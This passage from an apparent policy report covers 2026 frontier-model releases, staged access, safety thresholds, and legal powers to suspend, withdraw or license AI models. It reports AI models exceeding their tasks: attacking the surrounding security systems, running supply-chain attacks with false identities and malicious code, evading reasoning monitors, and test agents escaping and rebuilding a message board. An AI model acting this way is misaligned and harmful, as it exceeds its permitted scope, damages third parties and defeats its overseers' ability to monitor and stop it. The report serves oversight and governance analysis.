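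OpenAI then built a new test based on the incident, in which models faced very hard hacking exercises and had an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The strongest version of GPT-5.6, which was already on general release by then, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of runs with its normal safeguards switched off.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went through more stages before release. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule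 out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI also restricted internal use for a period before most of its own programmers could use Astra. It drew on this experience for the public release, adapting its internal monitoring for outside customers, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The monitoring checks for unauthorised actions and can stop them.

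OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and more defenders were to be added later. Even a delay of a few days frustrated customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. That frustration would have made it hard for OpenAI to extend the stage for anything but a clear and serious fault.

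AISI had tested Astra before the public release. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), describes simulated exercises that asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity test. Astra sometimes went further and attacked software projects that its target depended on, for example by inventing false identities and submitting malicious code. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, more often than GPT-5.6 did.

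The two models had ranked the other way round in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 did so 56 per cent of the time. Neither test let safeguards interfere with the model, so safeguards can't explain the difference. The scenarios differed, and Astra's training may have prepared it better for OpenAI's. On 9 September OpenAI amended the system card to explain how its test related to Astra's training, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove that the model is reliable in other settings. A customer who read only OpenAI's headline result would have had a much more favourable impression of Astra than one who read AISI's.

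On 4 September, Gooding wrote about some of AISI's findings in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, an update OpenAI had launched in November, took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

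These results support OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical. But AISI ran the tests with the safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with either model. AISI's summary doesn't date the tests, so it's unclear whether OpenAI knew the results before it launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Conditions set in advance

The Astra release shows that a threshold set in advance can slow a developer down. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before any model came close to it, and applying it delayed the company's schedule somewhat. But the threshold determines only when a model needs stronger safeguards, and OpenAI decided for itself how strong they must be. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6. OpenAI did not give a minimum acceptable refusal rate in its announcement.

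OpenAI also released Astra despite a warning sign. Developers try to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than GPT-5.6 at controlling this reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously, and it had other evidence that Astra broke rules less often. It would still be useful to know how far this monitoring could deteriorate before OpenAI held a model back.

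Anthropic's condition for releasing Mythos-level abilities was even less specific. It required safeguards that "reliably prevent misuse". Neither company has published anything like the pass marks for Legion Health's prescription pilot in Utah.

Other developers are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every point would score 54 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to competitors, which would allow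 standards to fall across the industry.

These scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Part of the shortfall also comes from unsettled science. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, which makes a precise limit hard to justify. Aviation, by contrast, had decades of accidents to learn from. But companies don't need new science to give an internal auditor a role in safety decisions, and seven of the 12 policies scored zero on that.

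California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own safety policies, as Stelling and colleagues note. This could make the policies even vaguer, because a company that promises to stop at a particular test result risks a fine if it carries on, while one that promises only to consider stopping risks very little. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every policy to include a measurable stopping point.

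### Is gradual release worth it?

Developers argue that gradual release gives society time to learn about a new technology and adapt. The 2026 releases give this argument some support. Staged access gave defenders a head start that a sudden public release in April would not have, and Mozilla and other Glasswing partners used it to repair flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. Software companies also started issuing patches faster, and Anthropic learned which industries it had left out.

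Competition limits how long a head start can last. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack, but within a month, by early May, AISI had found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 could complete it too. Each model succeeded in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equally good at it, since a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could produce that result.

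AISI also estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap held, models that anyone could download and nobody could withdraw would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Anthropic expected many companies to have models that capable within 6 to 12 months. A restricted stage is therefore most useful if defenders can finish their repairs within a few months, and defenders of open-source software clearly weren't on course to do so.

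If rivals are about to release similar models, holding one model back achieves less, which can be an argument for a shorter stage. The rivals' coming releases can also be an argument for a better stage, because they make it more urgent to give defenders early access and to pay for people who can check and repair the flaws.

The stages have also become very short:

| Model | First users | Time until general release | Who set the date |
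|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Research partners; smaller versions for the public | Almost nine months | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks, then public with safeguards | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved organisations | 13 days | OpenAI, with government approval |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations | Days, according to the plan | OpenAI |

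The software industry usually allows 90 days to fix a flaw, so even if Anthropic had reported every flaw on the programme's first day, the public release nine weeks later would have come before the deadline for fixing them. Thirteen days is too short to reveal slow harms, such as users' growing dependence on a model, or the ways around its safeguards that attackers find over time. These problems emerge only after the general release, when all users are exposed to them.

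AISI, the US government and private firms all tested models in 2026, so the objection that developers evaluate themselves is partly out of date. Some of the findings were unwelcome. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, found that Astra solved 39 per cent of a set of hard hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6. But AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and its warning about Astra did not stop the release. Developers still choose when to release a model and decide which result matters most when tests disagree.

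In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreeing on common checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the idea the same day. Common checkpoints could reduce the pressure to release a model before a rival does, provided the companies also agree on what counts as failing one. Perez points out that these proposals deal with how quickly companies develop new models and don't address how anyone would stop a model already in use.

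## Withdrawing a frontier model: practice, powers and proposals

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model offline three days after its public release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version for Glasswing's partners. On 12 June it received a letter placing both models under export controls, which meant it had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

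The controls depended on a person's nationality, regardless of location. The law firm Steptoe explained that giving a foreign national access to export-controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

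The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier to filter risky requests.

Officials feared that hostile users could exploit the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. They gave Anthropic no details in the letter and never published the order or its legal basis. The concern was bipartisan. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning.

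Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported weakness was narrow and that it knew of no resulting harm. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A group of outside security experts headed by Alex Stamos also objected that the controls had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

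Anthropic had the stronger case on the published evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were already strong, which weakens the case for the suspension. Officials may have known something they couldn't publish. A brief precautionary halt can also be reasonable when the evidence is weak, but the government didn't say what result would end this one.

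Before 12 June, Fable 5 would stay in use unless the government acted. The order reversed that default, so the model would stay off unless the government acted. Anthropic trained and tested a new safeguard within 18 days. Makers of provisionally listed German health apps also have to produce evidence or lose their listing, but they know from the start what they have to prove.

### What customers lost

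Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Steptoe warned that a team relying on a single model could lose it without notice and for an unknown length of time, and advised firms not to let anything critical depend on one tool. Global firms might even have to decide based on citizenship which staff could use which tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* similarly advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality.

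Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software had fewer alternatives, and some outside the United States waited longer than the American ones. Most other customers could turn to Anthropic's older models or to rivals such as GPT-5.5. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many did so or how much work stopped.

Withdrawing a model achieves less when people can switch to substitutes. Suppose a model causes serious harm in 10 of every million uses, and the models that people switch to cause it in 8. Withdrawing the first model then prevents only 2 cases per million uses, a fifth of the cases it caused.

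The suspension showed that a developer can switch off a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's own computers) within hours. For such a model, the technical part of *r*, the chance of successful withdrawal in the earlier worked example, is therefore close to 1. The suspension is much weaker evidence about the political part. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, hardly long enough for anyone to reorganise their work around it, and it was back in under three weeks.

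### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is better evidence about users' attachment to a model, because people had been using it for almost 15 months. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested immediately. Some had built their working habits around the old model, and others described it as a friend and found GPT-5 cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

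OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because free users couldn't choose it. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its decision.

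The GPT-4o episode supports Collingridge's view that withdrawal gets harder as use spreads. It also suggests that people may become attached to the quality that makes a model risky. An April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users, and many of those who wanted the model back valued its warmth. But no regulator had found GPT-4o dangerous, so the episode can't show whether users would fight as hard for a model that had proved harmful.

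The second removal succeeded after GPT-5 and its successors had been available for six months and most people had already switched to them. A regulator who wants to withdraw a popular model would therefore do well to ensure that customers have a replacement and time to get used to it. That isn't possible in an emergency, when every extra week of use could do damage.

### Copies that nobody can recall

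A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the original page, but it can't find or disable the copies. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating.

Published weights also rule out the kind of repair that brought Fable 5 back. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it without any filter and often train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

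American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had built from customers' faces without proper consent, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez points out that an outsider can't readily verify such a deletion, and that further training may make a derived model hard to recognise. A sworn statement may work for one known company, but not for thousands of anonymous people who have downloaded a model.

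Withdrawing a hosted model may not fully reverse its release, because another developer may already have distilled it. In distillation, a developer trains a second model on the first one's outputs so that the second acquires some of the same abilities. The developer can keep using the second model after the first goes offline, and the original company's safeguards won't apply to it. Even a few days of public access may be enough to collect useful outputs.

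An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, may also have sent messages, made payments and changed records, and none of this disappears when the model goes offline. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and stopping activity at one may leave it running at another. For example, stopping the model doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed.

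After OpenAI's test agents escaped in the summer of 2026, the company rebuilt the service they had been using and wiped the message board they had created. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the agents built a new board within days of testing resuming. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July, so an off switch would have been of little use to them before then.

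Changes to how work is organised may last longest after a model is withdrawn. If a company moves its translators to other jobs because a model does their work, switching off the model won't bring the translators back. Some lasting effects are good. For example, the software flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired stay repaired even if the model that found them is withdrawn.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

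Perez tried to measure how often harmful AI systems get stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents by what, if anything, had stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez excluded cases where AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system.

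Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private bodies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that someone could have used an existing means of stopping the system. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) was missing. Among agents and other highly autonomous systems, the technology was missing more often (30 cases) than the authority (5).

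The database collects cases that went wrong and may omit systems that someone quietly stopped in time, so these figures don't show that 80 per cent of all harmful AI goes unchecked. The two language models' answers matched in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance. After a recheck of 24 difficult cases in which the answers had matched, Perez changed five.

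The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child. The share of legal gaps is large partly because Perez classifies deepfakes and similar content as a problem of missing legal duties. Someone who sees them mainly as a technical problem would get a smaller share.

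An expiry date would have made no difference to most of these incidents, because a car crash or a fake video causes harm long before any renewal date. It might have helped with COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers and defendants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, yet courts kept using it for years. According to Perez, no institution was responsible for reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it. A renewal date would at least have required someone to decide whether courts should keep using it.

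Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or be able to stop it. The proportion is low partly because thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, which mostly have no legal force of their own. All seven are among the other eighteen. Only three of the seven, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, deal with halting a system in operation. The others mainly concern a service or its use.

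### Who could set an expiry date

An expiry date has to apply to a permission, and the United States doesn't require permission for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to take Fable 5 offline.

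The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a clearer power to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could also order a company to recall published weights, but the company couldn't retrieve them. The Act sets no end date for models, so a model stays on the market unless the Commission acts.

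In July, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Large developers would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing answers, cut off access to it or block a particular pattern of use. They would also have to preserve its weights and records so investigators could find out what went wrong.

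Two stronger proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or public use, and would let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

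SAFE would also create a power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger after release, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. This power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If OpenAI kept releasing a new version every two months, as it has since July, it would release nine more before then.

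How much the government must prove matters as much as who holds the power. In June, Anthropic said that it wanted a statutory power to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The weakness in Fable 5, as Anthropic described it, would hardly have met that test. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft.

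The common checkpoints Dario Amodei proposed in September could delay the next model, but they don't limit how long an existing one stays in use. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

| Power or proposal | Who could stop a model in use | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | The model stays; once under controls, it stays off |
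| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody | The model stays |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The model stays |
| AI Kill Switch Act, not passed | The homeland security secretary | The model stays |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The commerce secretary | The model stays |
| MONITOR Act, not passed | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new model waits for approval; an approved one stays |
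| Amodei's checkpoints | Nobody outside the company | The model stays |

None of these makes a model's permission lapse by default. MONITOR comes closest because a company would need approval before release, but nothing in Hashim and colleagues' account suggests that this approval would expire. Lawmakers have considered a sunset clause for another part of AI law. Roll Call reported that a House bill of June 2026 would have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. The bill set no end date for the models themselves.

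### What an expiry clause would need

If Congress passed a licensing law like MONITOR and limited each approval to six months, the law would have to define what expires, because if every new version got its own six months, a company that updated its model every two months would never reach a renewal date. Licensing the service would work better. The company could then make updates within a plan approved in advance, as the FDA allows for medical devices, with each update tested against the version the regulator originally approved.

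The licence should state the success criterion from the first day. The criterion might allow no more than one serious unauthorised action per million agentic tasks. Showing this would require three million tasks without such an action, which a popular model might complete within days, so sample size would rarely be a problem.

Noticing the harm would be harder. An independent evaluator would need to measure what share of serious cases the monitors catch, which requires access to the company's records and permission to stage incidents. The French video trial mostly lacked such checks. The evaluator's report should arrive at least two months before the licence ends, so that there is time to fix a fault or find another supplier.

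Expiry also needs a timetable. On the licence's last day, the company could stop accepting new customers and give existing ones 30 days to leave, with a longer period for hospitals and other essential services. The regulator could shorten these periods to hours if the danger were immediate. A regulator that can choose only between full renewal and complete withdrawal will usually renew, so it should be able to renew the licence for a narrower group, much as the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again before Fable 5 returned.

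The law should specify what happens to a frontier model if its maker goes to court, as the maker of the German migraine app sinCephalea did. Keeping the model in full use during an appeal would give the company a strong reason to appeal, but taking it offline could let a mistaken refusal ruin the company before a judge had heard the case. Restricting the model to existing customers until a court had ruled, within perhaps 60 days, would reduce both risks.

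Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". A developer could test its own by cutting off a random 1 per cent of consenting business customers for an hour and recording what fails. Comparing them with the rest would make this a small randomised trial of dependence on the model. Repeating the trial every few months could show whether withdrawal was getting harder, as theories of lock-in predict.

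Publishing the weights would need a separate decision, because no later vote could reverse it. Perez cites researchers who have proposed a technical remedy in the form of AI chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a digital licence. This would work like a sunset clause for hardware, and it could stop people from running copies of a published model. But existing chips don't have the feature, and a small distilled model may run on an ordinary computer. Whoever issued the licences would also have enormous power over everyone who used the chips.

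### Objections to an expiry clause

A renewal date would give the government leverage over a company, which it could use for purposes unrelated to safety. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove observed that the possibility of another shutdown could also create uncertainty about Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. If its models needed a new licence every six months, an official could hint that cooperating on other matters would make renewal easier.

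This is a serious objection, but the government already has such leverage. It took Fable 5 offline under an order that it never published. A law with written criteria, an independent agency, published reasons and a quick appeal would limit officials more than export controls did. Without those protections, an expiry clause would probably make political pressure worse, because officials would have an opportunity to apply it twice a year.

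GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months, and businesses often keep an older model because their software depends on it. This weakens another possible objection, that the clause is unnecessary because companies replace models so quickly. The objection is stronger against long licences. A three-year licence tied to a single version would expire after most customers had left, and the review would provide little information about the models then in use.

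If a sunset clause applied only to some developers, users could switch to a similar model from another company or country, or to one with published weights. A regulator would therefore need to apply the same test to every hosted model of similar ability. Even then, it couldn't withdraw a foreign model that people had already downloaded, and strict rules for hosted models might encourage companies to publish weights instead. The clause would be most effective for abilities that only a few hosted models have, and other models may gain those abilities within months.

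Businesses that build on a frontier model already risk losing it at short notice. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours, and OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o. A licence that could end in six months might make businesses hesitate, but a date known in advance would be easier to plan for. If it led more customers to keep a second supplier ready, as Steptoe recommends, it would also make withdrawal easier.

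Renewal might become routine, as it has for many temporary laws. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion worth of computing, with much of the buying spread over many years. A company with such commitments needs steady income, and a regulator might be afraid to refuse a licence if refusal could bankrupt the company or disrupt the stock market. A criterion set in advance would make a refusal easier to defend, but it couldn't remove that pressure.

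A licence to sell a model wouldn't cover its developer's internal use of it. A developer whose licence had lapsed could still use the model to write code or train its successor. Internal use can affect outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own tests. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, and an expiry clause could cover internal use too. That would be harder to enforce than an expiry clause on sales, because no customers would notice if the developer kept running the model.
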